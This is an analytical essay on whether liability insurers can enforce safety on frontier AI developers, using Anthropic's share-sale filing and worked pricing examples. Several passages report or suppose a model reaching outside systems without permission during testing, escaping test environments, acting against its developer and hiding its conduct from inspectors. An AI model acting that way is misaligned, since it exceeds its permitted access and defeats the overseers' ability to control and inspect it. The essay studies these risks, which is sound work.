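# Can Insurers Enforce AI Safety When the Worst Losses Are Uninsurable?

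## How liability insurance gives insurers a say in safety

Under a liability insurance contract, a company pays an insurer a regular fee, and the insurer pays the damages the company comes to owe other people. An insurer can refuse to cover a company it thinks careless, or require certain precautions as a condition of coverage. Some scholars and policymakers want insurers to use that power on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The main obstacle is that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic warned of this in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October before selling its shares to the public.

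Anthropic wrote that no single insurer may have enough capacity for harm on that scale, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may not either (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Fortune, 2026). Capacity is the amount of loss that an insurer, or the market as a whole, is able and willing to cover. Anthropic added that insurers may also lack the expertise (reported in *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, EconoTimes, 2026). It conceded that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

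Companies write such warnings defensively, and their lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, because a shareholder will struggle to sue over a risk that the company disclosed. Readers also disagreed about the tone of this list. Nolan thought it perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures from any company going public, while the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing the danger down. But the point about insurance has outside support. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites an assessment in which generative AI fails outright three parts of a nine-part test of whether a risk is insurable: the largest possible loss is too big, nobody knows how often losses will occur, and insurers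 cannot see what their customers are doing with the technology. More capital would help with the first problem but not the other two.

### How a company comes to owe damages

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. It usually starts with a claim that a company injured someone, damaged their property or cost them money. To win, the claimant often has to show negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Other claims rest on a product defect, a right such as copyright, or a contract such as an indemnity, which is a promise to pay a customer's losses if someone sues the customer. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reported that Anthropic has given indemnities with no upper limit. Many disputes never reach a verdict because the two sides agree on a sum.

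Frontier developers already face several kinds of claims. CSIS notes that OpenAI faces copyright suits from the New York Times and a group of authors, as well as a suit from the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write malicious software that shuts down a hospital. The hospital would have to persuade a court that the developer should pay as well as the criminal, and courts have settled little of the law on when developers are liable for such misuse. If the hospital loses the case, the developer's insurer owes nothing beyond legal defence costs, however bad the damage was. So the insurer's interest in preventing harm depends first on what courts make developers pay for.

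### What the insurer pays

An insurer first decides whether to take on a risk, at what price (the premium) and on what conditions, a process called underwriting. It then pays damages and settlements, and usually legal fees, within the policy's terms. The customer pays the first part of any loss, called the deductible, and the insurer pays no more than the policy limit. Exclusions remove some kinds of loss from cover. Much of what a company can lose in an accident also falls outside liability insurance. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic lists regulatory costs and damaged customer trust alongside liability, and liability insurance cannot restore that trust.

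A single insurer will seldom provide all the cover a large company wants, so the company's broker combines several policies into a tower. Each insurer covers a layer, which is the part of a loss between two amounts, and pays only once the loss exceeds the lower amount. For example, an imaginary developer might have a deductible of $10 million and $300 million of cover, which is roughly the ceiling that CSIS reports for OpenAI.

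| Part of the loss | Who pays | Most they can owe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First $10 million | The developer (deductible) | $10 million |
| $10 million to $60 million | Insurer A | $50 million |
| $60 million to $160 million | Insurer B | $100 million |
| $160 million to $310 million | Insurer C | $150 million |
| Above $310 million | The developer again | Everything it owns |

On a $40 million claim, the developer pays $10 million, Insurer A pays $30 million, and Insurers B and C pay nothing. On a $200 million claim, A and B each pay their full limit and C pays $40 million. On a $1.5 billion claim, all three insurers pay their full limits, a total of $300 million, and the developer must pay the other $1.2 billion. Exclusions can change these payments. Insurers higher in a tower commonly adopt the wording of the policy at the bottom, so if Insurer A excludes copyright claims, the developer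 may have no copyright cover from any of the three.

Insurers buy reinsurance to pass on part of their own risk. Insurer C, for example, might keep $50 million of its $150 million layer and pay a reinsurer to carry the other $100 million. Reinsurers therefore influence what coverage the developer can buy, even though the developer never deals with them. If C's reinsurer declines AI losses, C must carry the whole $150 million itself, sell a smaller layer or exclude those losses.

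Insurers can promise far more in total than they hold in capital, because only a few customers have large claims in a normal year. That works as long as the claims have separate causes. Correlated losses, in which one cause harms many policyholders at once, can leave an insurer unable to pay. AI makes such losses more likely, since thousands of businesses may build on the same model. CSIS warns that one model's failure could produce thousands of claims from companies with nothing else in common, and compares this to terrorism or a pandemic.

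### Why an insurer might want to prevent accidents

Insurer A has collected its premium for the year and may owe up to $50 million. If there is a 4% chance of a claim that uses the whole limit, the expected cost is $2 million. A precaution that halved that chance would save A an expected $1 million, so A could afford to require it, help pay for it or offer a discount to developers that adopt it. Such conditions also counter moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. Without them, insurance could make customers more careless than they would be with no cover.

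This interest in safety is limited, even for small losses. An insurer can accept a dangerous customer if the premium is high enough. It gains most from prevention after it has set the premium, or when a cheap check lets it identify careful customers and attract them with lower premiums than its competitors charge.

To have a say in safety, insurers also need customers who cannot easily do without cover. CSIS gives an example from shipping, where nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance against spills and collisions. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used financial sanctions to cut off that insurance for ships carrying Iranian crude. Because the ports turned uninsured ships away, owners stopped taking the cargoes, and Iran's oil exports plummeted. A frontier AI developer can refuse cover more easily. Some business customers will insist that their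 suppliers carry it, but Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash before its share sale at $131 billion, more than 400 times the cover in the imaginary tower. A company with that much cash can pay most claims itself and turn down an insurer whose conditions it dislikes.

Some hope that insurers could still bind frontier developers, because developers cannot easily solve one problem alone. A company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warns in its filing that holding back a release could hurt its competitive position. Mowshowitz thinks the company will bring in outside evaluators on its own but sees slowing development as something for the whole industry. If the same few insurers and reinsurers backed every developer, they could write one set of safety conditions into all the policies, and no developer would fall behind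 by meeting them.

Fire insurance offers a precedent. Underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes became law in most places partly because, according to CSIS, insurers grade communities on how strictly they enforce the codes. Insurers can also revise their conditions at each renewal, while a legislature may take years to pass a statute. Cyber insurance is a closer parallel, but CSIS is less consistent about it. It credits underwriters with shaping how companies protect their networks, but also concedes that the market never built the means to verify what customers did.

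Another objection, which CSIS raises against its own argument, is democratic. Nobody elects insurers, and they have no duty to weigh any public interest beyond their own losses. That may not matter much with house fires, because the insurer's losses are roughly the same as the public's. With AI the two can differ, and the gap depends on the size of the loss.

### Routine, catastrophic and existential losses

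A routine loss is one that a developer and its insurers can pay and stay in business, even if the sum is very large. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of copyright infringement. Sellers reports that its insurance did not fully cover the settlement, and Semafor reported that some of the money would come from the company's own funds. The settlement is five times what the imaginary tower could pay, but little more than 1% of the cash that Mowshowitz counts. Routine losses also leave records that underwriters can learn from, and this one gives them a reason to ask the next customer where its training data came from.

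A catastrophic loss is one that is payable in principle, but not by the developer and its insurers. An example would be an attack on a power grid, carried out with a model's help, that leaves a large region without electricity for weeks. Nolan reports that Anthropic's SEC filing names attacks on infrastructure among the possible misuses of its models. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the company concedes people have already got around its safeguards and may do so again. After such an attack, claimants and courts would still exist, and the economy as a whole would have enough money to pay for the damage.

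If the damages came to $500 billion, the three insurers in the tower would pay $300 million, or six cents in every hundred dollars, and the developer would owe the rest. A company like Anthropic could pay a good deal of it. Anthropic sold stock at $83 a share in a sale that closed on 20 November (Anthropic 2026), and the breakdown it gave when pricing the shares implies that the company itself received about $92 billion before fees (Anthropic 2026). Together with the earlier $131 billion, that is about $223 billion, less than half the damages. Some of that money would not be available to victims, since Mowshowitz estimates that the company has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. A developer with too few assets to pay the damages a court could order is called judgment-proof. Victims would bear the unpaid damages unless a government stepped in.

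An existential loss, most clearly human extinction, would leave no one to file a claim or pay it. According to ABC News, Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Even an underwriter who believed the 25% figure would have no extinction claims to budget for, so the premium would be the same as if the risk did not exist.

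The catastrophic tail consists of catastrophic and existential losses, which are rare and very large. Advocates of insurance most want to prevent these losses, but insurers would pay for only a small fraction of them. Insurers could still help prevent some of them. Protecting a model from theft, for example, might avert both an ordinary lawsuit and an attack on a power grid, so an insurer worried only about the lawsuit could still require that protection. Other precautions matter only for losses in the tail, and an insurer with $50 million at stake has little reason to require them. The question is whether insurers keep their influence over safety when losses go from routine to catastrophic and existential, and if they don't, whether some other arrangement could restore it.

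## Why a policy limit weakens an insurer's interest in preventing catastrophe

Suppose a court orders a developer to pay damages of X after an accident, and the developer has insurance up to a policy limit of L. The insurers pay the smaller of the two amounts, min(X, L), even though the people harmed have lost X. An accident that does a hundred times more damage than the limit therefore costs the insurers no more than one that just reaches it.

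A single limit usually applies to all the lawsuits that follow from one mistake, however many people sue. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of a technology company with a limit of $5 million per claim. If one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, its insurer owes $5 million in total. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up, and favours using insurers to regulate frontier AI.

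### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has a $2 billion policy limit and faces three possible accidents. The expected annual loss from each accident is the loss it would cause multiplied by its chance of happening that year.

| Size of accident | Chance per year | Expected total loss | Insurers would pay | Expected insured loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | 10% | $5 million | $50 million | $5 million |
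| $2 billion | 1% | $20 million | $2 billion | $20 million |
| $500 billion | 0.1% | $500 million | $2 billion | $2 million |
| All three | | $525 million | | $27 million |

The largest accident makes up 95% of society's expected loss but only 7% of the insurers'.

Insurers gain from a precaution only the amount by which it reduces the expected value of min(X, L), the loss up to the policy limit, while society gains the full reduction in the expected value of X. Halving the chances of the two smaller accidents saves insurers and society the same $12.5 million a year. Halving the chance of the largest accident saves society $250 million a year but saves insurers only $1 million. A precaution that halved the chances of all three would therefore save society $262.5 million a year and insurers $13.5 million.

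Now suppose a safety measure costs $5 million a year and works only against the largest accident. Society would get back 50 times the cost. The insurers would lose $4 million a year if they paid for it, and they would gain little by insisting that the developer pay. They have even less reason to want measures that make a catastrophe smaller without making it less likely. An emergency plan that cut the $500 billion loss to $50 billion would save society $450 million a year, but the insurers would save nothing because they would still owe their $2 billion.

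Trout makes a similar point about legal standards, writing that "insurers only care about the portion of accident costs they must cover". If courts require only a certain level of care, an insurer is unlikely to offer discounts for care well above it, since the extra care prevents harm that its customer would not have to pay for. A policy limit similarly removes the insurer's interest in preventing the part of a loss that exceeds the limit.

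Splitting the cover into layers divides this small interest further. If one insurer carries the first $500 million and another carries the remaining $1.5 billion, halving the chance of the largest accident reduces the first insurer's expected claims by $250,000 a year and the second's by $750,000. These savings would not pay for many inspectors able to assess a frontier model, and each insurer would prefer that the other pay for them.

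A higher limit would help only partly. Trout puts the largest single policies in the low billions of dollars, for customers such as airlines and nuclear operators, and thinks that no company's combined cover exceeds $20 billion. Even with a $20 billion limit, halving the chance of the largest accident would save the insurers $10 million a year, or 4% of what it would save society. A higher limit also increases moral hazard, because the developer passes more of the loss to its insurers.

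### What the developer stands to lose

The developer pays for losses above the policy limit until it runs out of money. A company with $10 million in assets loses the same $10 million whether it causes $100 million of damage or $10 billion, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger accident. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. The company's own wealth acts as a second policy limit. Such a company also has little reason to buy insurance against damages it could never be made to pay, which is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory.

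Trout reports strong evidence of this behaviour in studies of environmental damage, and cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling companies as evidence that compulsory insurance can help. One theoretical result suggests an opposite effect. Precautions can be cheap for the owners of a nearly bankrupt company, because its creditors and victims might otherwise have taken the money. But Trout, following Shavell, notes that this effect fades as accidents become less likely, so it does little to encourage precautions against rare catastrophes.

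The problem affects some frontier developers more than others. In 2025 Trout considered which of them could survive a sudden bill of $20 billion, the most that insurers could plausibly cover. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but many start-ups could not. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, looked likely to fail unless its investors put in more money. Trout was unsure about OpenAI, then worth $300 billion.

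These figures are badly out of date. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*). A $20 billion bill would take about 9% of the roughly $223 billion it has after its share sale. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes it had issued (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over the same six months.

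OpenAI is harder to judge. It reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). That would cover little more than half of Trout's $20 billion bill. Trout thought OpenAI might raise more money after a disaster, but days before Deutscher's report, Tangermann (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* that the company had struggled to raise as much as it wanted even without one.

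So the judgment-proof problem has largely gone away for Anthropic at $20 billion in damage, but not at $500 billion. In the worked example, the insurers would pay $2 billion, a developer with $223 billion would pay everything it has, and victims would not be paid the other $275 billion. Halving the chance of that accident would be worth about $112 million a year to the developer and $1 million to its insurers. A rich developer therefore has over a hundred times as much financial reason as its insurers to prevent the catastrophe, even though it too would leave most of the damage unpaid.

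The owners may have more to lose than the company's cash. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), or $1.3 trillion according to Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026). On either figure, the company could in principle sell enough new shares to pay $500 billion in damages, and its existing shareholders would bear the cost. But it would be selling those shares after the catastrophe. If its value had already fallen by 62% from the lower figure, or by 72% from the higher one, the whole company would be worth less than the damages. A fall of that size is easy to imagine. Nolan reports that Anthropic gets about a quarter of its revenue from five customers and nearly half through cloud marketplaces that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run, so a few decisions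 by other companies could cut its income sharply.

If Anthropic went bankrupt, suppliers whose contracts it had broken would probably file claims alongside the people it had harmed. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's spending commitments at $441 billion, just over half of Mowshowitz's estimate.

These commitments affect the company's incentives before any accident. Trout describes work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who point out that the owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its present assets. Owners may take even more care than they should if a lawsuit is the most likely cause of bankruptcy. But if the company is more likely to fail because business is bad, they take less care than the simple judgment-proof model predicts, because spending on safety brings that failure closer. Williams estimates that Anthropic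 needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending on computing power. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, so slow growth looks like a nearer danger than a lawsuit.

A developer can also misjudge the risk. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that the most successful developers are probably the ones that underestimate it most, since they spend less on caution and move faster. If the developer in the example believed the chance of the largest accident was one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, halving that chance would seem worth only $11 million a year. An insurer with a more realistic estimate could correct this by charging for the true risk, but it would charge only for the $2 billion it covers.

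These companies' leaders think about more than damages. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash ready for a major accident. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect a majority of the company's board. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a sound governance body but not a safety body. Such motives could make a developer more careful than the arithmetic suggests, or less careful if its leaders believe winning the race is the safest outcome. They also make it doubtful that a somewhat higher premium would change much.

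### Whether preventing smaller accidents also prevents larger ones

Advocates of insurance can accept this arithmetic and still reply that an insurer need not care about the catastrophic tail if the precautions it demands for its own reasons also protect against it. Trout argues that reducing catastrophic but survivable risks should also reduce existential ones, to the extent that the two are correlated. In a 2024 paper, Trout adds that raising a developer's liability much above $200 billion would probably not make the developer more careful, because it would already be taking the precautions worth taking. If both premises hold, an insurer's indifference to the largest losses does little harm.

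The premise that effort levels off once enough money is at stake is broadly plausible, since a company facing ruin has strong reasons to be careful whatever the exact size of the bill. But Trout offers $200 billion as an illustration, without supporting measurements. The figure is also ten times the most cover Trout thinks any company can buy, and a hundred times the limit in the worked example. If effort keeps rising until about $200 billion is at stake, an insurer with $2 billion at stake is far below the level at which more exposure stops mattering. The premise better supports plain liability, because a developer with $223 billion of its own would already be at that level.

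Trout's definition of care is also a problem. Economists distinguish the care someone takes during an activity, such as driving slowly, from how much of the activity they do, such as how many miles they drive. Trout expects liability above $200 billion to lower activity without raising care, and treats this as a reason to cap liability. But if a particular model is too dangerous to release, not releasing it is the precaution that matters. Someone worried about losing control of advanced AI might want the reduction in activity that Trout wants to avoid.

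The other premise, that smaller and larger accidents have common causes, fits some cases well. Nolan reports that Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its model got into real outside systems without permission during security testing. The same failure could recur with a more capable model and a more important system. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules. Better customer screening would reduce ordinary fraud and might also stop someone who wanted help with a weapon.

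In other cases, Trout's own account of competition gives reason to doubt that fixing everyday errors also protects well against catastrophe. AI companies work hard to stop models from making things up because customers want reliable products. Trout argues that this commercial pressure does not extend to catastrophic risks, which are too rare and uncertain for safety work on them to win customers. As evidence, Trout cites reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on control of superhuman AI. If fixing everyday errors did protect well against catastrophe, competition would already be giving the public much of that protection, and Trout would have less reason to call for insurance. A survey of machine learning researchers adds only weak evidence, because it measures opinion rather than what reduces risk. In that survey, 70% wanted safety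 research to have more priority, but the share who wanted "much more" was smaller when the question gave everyday problems, such as biased decisions, as examples of that research.

The reply is more convincing if the link is between accidents costing billions and those costing hundreds of billions. An insurer that covered a model's escape onto outside servers would have a reason to study escapes, regardless of how it viewed chatbot errors. This is why Trout wants compulsory insurance to concentrate on catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude.

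Reducing small accidents could even make a catastrophe more likely. Trout suggests that AI accidents have stayed small partly because companies are slow to adopt unreliable models for high-stakes work, such as the core activities of banks. More reliable models would cause fewer small accidents, but banks and power companies would also come to depend on them, and a failure there could cost far more.

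In the worked example, suppose an insurer requires a precaution that halves the chance of the two smaller accidents, which saves society $12.5 million a year. If the precaution also makes the largest accident 5% less likely, society saves another $25 million, so even a weak link would be worth twice the benefit the insurer intended. But if the precaution makes the largest accident just 2.5% more likely, the extra expected loss of $12.5 million cancels the whole benefit.

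### Better security and a delayed release

The reply is strongest for security. Suppose a developer could halve the chance of each of the three accidents by spending $10 million a year to protect its models and customer data from thieves. The insurers would save $13.5 million, so they could pay for the whole programme and still save money, even if they ignored the $500 billion accident.

Ordinary criminals cause most of the losses that insurers pay for, while a foreign intelligence service might steal a model for use in a major attack. Suppose that defending against such a service would cost the developer another $20 million a year and would halve the remaining chance of the largest accident, from 0.05% to 0.025%. Society's expected losses would fall by $125 million a year, but the insurers' would fall by only $500,000. The insurers would therefore have good reason to demand the first security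 programme and almost none to demand the second.

A delayed release is a harder case. A developer's staff might see a small chance that a new model will act against the company's wishes and that nobody will be able to stop it. If another month of testing halved the chance of the $500 billion accident from 0.1% to 0.05%, without affecting the smaller accidents, the insurers would save $1 million in expected claims. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averages about $5.6 billion a month, so losing 3% of one month's revenue to a delay would cost it about $168 million.

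If Anthropic expected to pay damages only up to its $223 billion in cash, the delay would save it about $112 million and would not be worth the cost. If its shareholders expected to bear everything above the policy limit, the delay would save them about $249 million and they should want it. The decision depends on how much of the damage the developer expects to pay, and the insurers' $1 million does not change it in either case.

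Some of the $168 million would be sales lost to rivals, which hurts Anthropic more than it hurts society. In principle, an insurer that covered every frontier developer could remove that problem by making all of them wait. But with five developers like the one in the example, it would save only $5 million a year, which is a weak reason to antagonize its five largest AI customers. Waiting could also cost far more than 3% of a month's revenue. Mowshowitz infers from Anthropic's filing that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can get AI to help build better AI, and a month lost in that race might be hard to recover. If losing control of the model meant human extinction, the insurers would save nothing by delaying it.

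### How to measure the link

Incident records would be the most direct evidence of how strongly smaller and larger risks are linked. For each accident or near miss, investigators could record which safeguard failed, what would have fixed it, and whether the same failure in a more capable model could have caused a catastrophe. If most insured losses came from copyright disputes and bad advice, while most alarming near misses came from models getting out of their test environments, insurers would learn little about catastrophic risk from ordinary claims. Developers would have to share records they now have legal and commercial reasons to keep private.

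Researchers could test a particular precaution by applying it to a model and measuring its effect on both everyday failures and simulated severe ones, such as attempts to escape from a test environment or to help with an attack. If the precaution reduced both, that would support the reply, at least for that precaution. But a model may behave differently in a simulation than it would with real power, and the difference matters most for the accidents that nobody can safely stage.

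Comparing developers would be cheaper but less informative. If the companies with the fewest ordinary claims also did best in tests for catastrophic risks, the two results might share a cause, but there are too few frontier developers to rule out coincidence. Older hazardous industries have much longer records, so researchers could check whether chemical plants with fewer minor injuries also have fewer explosions, and whether insurers' inspections reduced both. Even a clear answer would not cover AI risks that have no industrial counterpart, such as a model that hides what it is doing from its inspectors.

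## How insurers price rare and very large losses

When a developer asks for cover, the underwriter has to decide whether the risk is insurable and, if so, price it with whatever evidence exists at the time. The underwriter cannot wait for long-term studies of how small and large AI accidents are linked.

### Which AI losses are insurable

Insurance works best for predictable risks. *Ideal Requisites for Insurability*, a chapter of an open textbook, describes an ideal risk as one where there are many similar things to insure, losses are accidental, and a catastrophe cannot occur. Insurers also want losses to be definite, so everyone can agree when a loss happened and what it cost, and they want to be able to calculate the probability of a loss. Hardly any real risk meets all these conditions.

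Researchers often use a longer checklist of nine criteria for insurability, which Berliner proposed in 1982. *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets* (Biener and Eling, 2012) sorts them into actuarial, market and societal groups. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry think tank, rated generative AI against all nine. It rated everything from copyright claims to disasters together, but routine and catastrophic losses differ a good deal in how well they meet the criteria.

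| Criterion | Routine losses, such as bad advice from a chatbot | Catastrophic losses, such as a long regional blackout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losses are random and independent | Partly: most claims have separate causes, but many businesses share a model | No: there are few developers, and attackers choose their targets |
| The largest possible loss is manageable | Yes, with a policy limit | Only if the limit leaves out most of the loss |
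| The average loss is moderate | Usually, despite a few huge settlements | No |
| Losses or policyholders are numerous | Increasingly | No |
| The insurer knows enough about the customer | Often not | No: developers know far more about their models |
| The premium covers the insurer's costs and is affordable | Usually, though small firms may struggle | Rich developers could pay, but nobody knows what price would cover the costs |
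| The policy limit is high enough to be useful | Often | No |
| Cover is consistent with public policy | Mostly, if it leaves out deliberate abuse | Doubtful if it makes developers less careful |
| The law permits cover and is reasonably stable | Courts are working it out | Largely untested |

An insurer can make almost any loss manageable by setting a low enough limit on what it pays. But that leaves the customer with cover far below its potential loss, which fails another criterion on the same list. For a $500 billion accident, no limit would satisfy both the insurer and the customer.

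The Geneva Association considers the largest possible loss, the average loss and the insurer's lack of information to be the worst problems. CSIS, which seems to refer to the same ratings, lists the frequency of losses instead of their average size. The difference matters because the association expects AI losses to become frequent enough to measure in the medium term. Waiting should therefore help underwriters with routine losses, but it will do little for catastrophes if these stay too rare to measure.

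The association also surveyed businesses that use AI and found that those that had experienced severe failures were among the keenest to buy cover. This is a sign of adverse selection, in which the customers most likely to make a claim are the most eager to buy. An insurer that cannot tell them apart from safer customers will charge everyone too little or drive the safer ones away.

### Building a premium

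An insurer's price has three parts:

premium = expected claims + expenses + risk load

The risk load compensates investors for supplying the capital that an insurer holds for a bad year. It equals that capital multiplied by the extra return investors require for putting it at risk. Biener and Eling divide the safety margin in a premium into a part that covers ordinary fluctuations in claims and a part that covers the possibility that the insurer has misjudged the odds.

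Suppose an insurer sells a $1 billion layer that has a 1% chance each year of a total loss and no chance of a partial one. Its expected claims are $10 million a year. To be sure of paying, it holds about $1 billion in capital, on which investors require an extra 8%, or $80 million. Ignoring expenses, the price is $90 million. (The insurer could count the premium itself towards the $1 billion, but this would lower every price in the example by the same 7% or so.)

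If the developer halves the chance of an accident, expected claims fall to $5 million. The insurer must still be able to pay $1 billion if the accident happens, so it holds the same capital and charges the same $80 million for it. The price therefore falls from $90 million to $85 million, a drop of less than 6%. If the chance had been 0.1% to begin with, halving it would have lowered the price from $81 million to $80.5 million.

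The $5 million discount is fair in that it equals the claims the insurer expects to avoid. But it is a weak signal of safety because other changes in price can easily outweigh it. If a bad hurricane season made capital scarce and investors required 8.5% instead of 8%, the price would return to $90 million, however careful the developer had been. The discount is also small for the customer. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $5 million about every 40 minutes.

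It would also take an insurer a long time to learn from claims whether the developer deserved the discount. If the yearly risk of an accident is 1%, the chance of going 50 years without one is 61%. If the yearly risk is 0.5%, the chance is 78%. Fifty years without a claim would therefore barely help an underwriter tell which risk the developer poses.

Actual quotes are just as hard to interpret. From conversations with insurers, Trout concludes that a few might cover catastrophic AI risks up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of about 6% to 10% of the limit, and that coverage would probably be unavailable much beyond $500 million. The example's price of 9% falls within that range, but an underwriter could reach it by assuming a 1% chance of loss and an 8% return on capital, or a 5% chance and a 4% return. A 6% quote would not cover the cost of capital in the example, so the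 insurer would have to hold less capital or accept a lower return.

Improving safety lowers the price much more when losses are routine. Take a $50 million layer with a 10% chance of a total loss each year. The insurer expects to pay $5 million, and it might need only $10 million of capital for this policy because most of its other customers will have no claim that year. The risk load is $0.8 million, so the price is $5.8 million. Halving the chance of a loss lowers the price to $3.3 million, a cut of 43%.

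Diversification could do the same for large losses. If the insurer sold 100 separate $1 billion layers on unrelated risks, each with a 1% chance of a total loss, it would average one loss a year, and the chance of more than five would be only about 0.05%. Capital of $5 billion, or $50 million per layer, would therefore cover its losses in almost any year. The risk load on each layer would drop from $80 million to $4 million, and the price from $90 million to $14 million. A customer that halved its chance of a loss would then pay about $9 million, or 36% less.

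But only a handful of frontier developers exist, not 100 independent ones, and they use similar methods and face the same attackers. If one cause could trigger all 100 layers at once, the insurer would need $100 billion, and each customer would again pay $90 million. Reinsurers might do better by combining AI risks with hurricane and earthquake risks, which have different causes. That works only if an AI accident doesn't also cause losses on their other policies, and the Geneva Association warns that generative AI losses may hit many lines of insurance at once.

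The assumption that capital stays the same when the danger falls also needs defending. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, describe a "safety-first" rule under which an insurer sets the highest chance of insolvency it will accept. If an insurer with only one policy applied this rule mechanically with a maximum of 0.6%, it would need $1 billion in capital against a 1% chance of a loss and none against a 0.5% chance, so its price could fall from $90 million to $5 million. But a customer would be foolish to buy the $5 million policy, because the insurer could not pay the claim.

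### Charging for doubt

The odds are known in these examples, but nobody knows them for a frontier model, and insurers also charge for that uncertainty. Kunreuther and colleagues use "ambiguity" to mean that experts disagree about the chance of a loss. They surveyed actuaries, who recommend prices, and underwriters and reinsurers, who decide what to sell.

In one scenario, underwriters priced liability cover for an underground tank of toxic chemicals. They were told to leave out expenses and profit. The best estimate in every version was a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, so the expected loss was always $10,000. When experts agreed on both the chance and the size of the loss, the average price was equivalent to $17,500. It rose to $27,000 when experts disagreed about the chance, to $24,400 when the chance was clear but the loss could be anything up to $2 million, and to $32,300 when both were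 uncertain.

The actuaries priced a warranty on a computer part that cost $100 to repair and had a 1% chance of failing. With 100,000 computers to cover, the expected cost was $1 each. Their median answers work out at these prices per computer:

| | Experts agree on the chance | Experts disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parts fail independently | $1.05 | $2.00 |
| Either every part fails or none does | $1.22 | $11.11 |

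Uncertainty about the odds of failure roughly doubled the price actuaries set when failures were independent and raised it ninefold when failures happened together. Only 14 to 22 actuaries priced each version, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the difference is large. Catastrophic AI losses involve both uncertain odds and failures that happen together.

Uncertainty sometimes makes reinsurers refuse to sell cover at all. Only 9% of the reinsurers replied to the survey, so the researchers also interviewed some. Those interviewed said they would probably still cover a risk that experts disagreed about, at a higher price. But they tended to refuse at any price if they thought they had not been told something important. A developer that keeps its safety tests secret gives them reason to think this.

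This caution may be sensible. If several insurers bid for the same customer, the one that most underestimates the danger tends to bid lowest, a problem known as the winner's curse. Trout suggests that insurers charge extra for uncertainty to protect themselves from it. But the charges can compound. One actuary in the survey added 25% for ambiguity, and if the underwriter and the reinsurer each did the same without noticing the duplication, the final price would be nearly double.

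A developer might therefore save more by sharing evidence about its models than by making them safer. In the tank example, halving the danger would have cut expected claims by $5,000, but clearing up the experts' doubts cut the price by $14,800. This incentive isn't bad, provided insurers can use the evidence to judge a particular developer, which is a separate problem.

The surveys are more than 30 years old, and respondents did not risk losing business by naming a high price for a hypothetical customer. In a real market, competition can push prices down. Trout notes that insurers entering a new field sometimes charge too little, to win customers and collect data on claims. Where claims take decades to arrive, underwriters may also be tempted to sell cheaply now and leave the losses to their successors. But Trout finds that insurers usually leave the market when faced with new catastrophic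 risks.

### Losses that may have no average

Better data would reduce some of this doubt, but it might not help much with heavy-tailed losses, whose chances fall slowly as their size grows. Suppose the yearly chance that an accident costs more than x million dollars is 1/√x. The chance is then 10% for a loss above $100 million, 1% for one above $10 billion, and 0.1% for one above $1 trillion. Each time the loss grows a hundredfold, its chance falls only tenfold, so the largest accidents contribute most to the expected loss. With no upper limit on the damage, the expected loss is infinite. An underwriter's average of past losses would jump with each record accident and never settle.

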